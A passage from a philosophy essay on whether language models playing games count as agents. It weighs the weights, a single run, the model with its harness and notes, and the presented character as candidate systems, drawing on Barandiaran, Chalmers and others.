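But if the bacterium does have agency, its agency must have a source other than a detailed world model or a self-model, and a game learner may lack that source. Barandiaran and colleagues describe their definition as minimal and allow that more complex agents will meet further conditions. On their view, planning and self-knowledge make an existing agent more sophisticated, but a machine that had only those would lack the basis of agency.

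The word "agency" seems more likely to cover two properties, keeping oneself going and pursuing outcomes flexibly, than a single property that one side has misunderstood. The bacterium has a lot of the first and little of the second, while Twin has none of the first and a good deal of the second. Animals usually have both, which may be why one word was enough for so long.

### Which system is the candidate

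Any property required for agency must belong to some system. Barandiaran and Almendros remark that it is hard to say what "the system" is in the case of GPT, because the input, the operations that transform it and the hardware underneath are different things. When a language model plays games, at least four things could count as the system.

The *weights* are a file of numbers. They have no single current goal, since one user can run them to win the game ls20 while another runs them to lose it as fast as possible. They contain lasting dispositions, such as a readiness to follow instructions, but no model of a game that the designers have kept private. Butlin specifies that claims about artificial agents concern particular running implementations, not algorithms in the abstract, which rules out an idle file as an agent.

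A single run is a better candidate for having goals and a world model, because the current hypothesis about how to win exists only within that run. But if nothing carries over, the run's goals and knowledge disappear when it ends, and it is hard to find stable preferences in something that lasts an hour.

The *model with its harness and notes* lasts longer and can do more. Twin's search for a route takes place in the harness, so any claim that Twin plans ahead is about the combined system. Whether the agent is autonomous also depends on whether we count the harness as part of it. Dung says that ChatGPT lacks autonomy because it acts only when somebody sends a prompt. On the island, the harness kept sending prompts by itself, so an agent that includes the harness kept itself going for thirty hours, while an agent without it had to be restarted repeatedly from outside.

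Barandiaran and Almendros compare GPT to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and runs his life from notes and photographs. The comparison suggests treating the notes as part of the agent. But Leonard would still look for food and shelter without his notes, whereas a model without any harness would do nothing.

The last candidate is the *character* that the model presents, such as Eko on the island. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or hardware. He calls this entity a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that looking for the entity's physical location is futile, and that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief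 is a real one.

Treating the character rather than the weights as the candidate for agency changes the verdict on preferences in particular. Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's finer rankings of outcomes shifted when it was writing a school essay instead of a news article. This is evidence of unstable preferences if the weights are the candidate, but if the characters are, there may be several of them, each with stable preferences of its own.

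| Candidate | Maintains itself | Learned what pays off later | Five dimensions | Interactive, autonomous and adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Training shaped them, but they produce nothing until somebody runs them | None while idle | No |
| One run | No | Yes, if the weights came from suitable training | Goals and planning, with little autonomy | Mostly, until it ends |
| Model, harness and notes | No | Yes, on the same condition | More autonomy, and more efficacy if it has tools | Yes, from one run to the next |
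| Character | No | Doubtful, since one round of training lies behind many characters | Perhaps reasons of its own | Yes, as long as its memory lasts |

Every candidate gets the same verdict on self-maintenance, so anyone who holds that standard doesn't need to decide where the system's boundaries are. For Abel and colleagues, each row is a different frame. Applying Tomasello's stages to Twin requires first deciding whether the planning in its harness is Twin's own. This problem doesn't arise for animals, because an animal's body sets its boundaries.

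One sensible rule is to assess the smallest system that contains everything the verdict relies on. For Twin, that system is the model, the harness and the code it has written, during a particular run. For Astra in the Provider Adapter, it is a run together with the reasoning that the adapter preserves. A smaller part may not be enough. An octopus's tentacle, for example, can respond flexibly to what it touches, but the purpose it serves belongs to the whole animal.

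The rule also explains why someone might draw the boundary even wider. Kenton and colleagues found that a thermostat counts as an agent only together with its designers. Similarly, Barandiaran and Almendros think that a person and a language model can form a joint kind of agency, closer to the person's own intentions than any earlier tool allowed. If we include whoever typed the instruction to win ls20, the combined system has a goal of its own, but the person supplies it.
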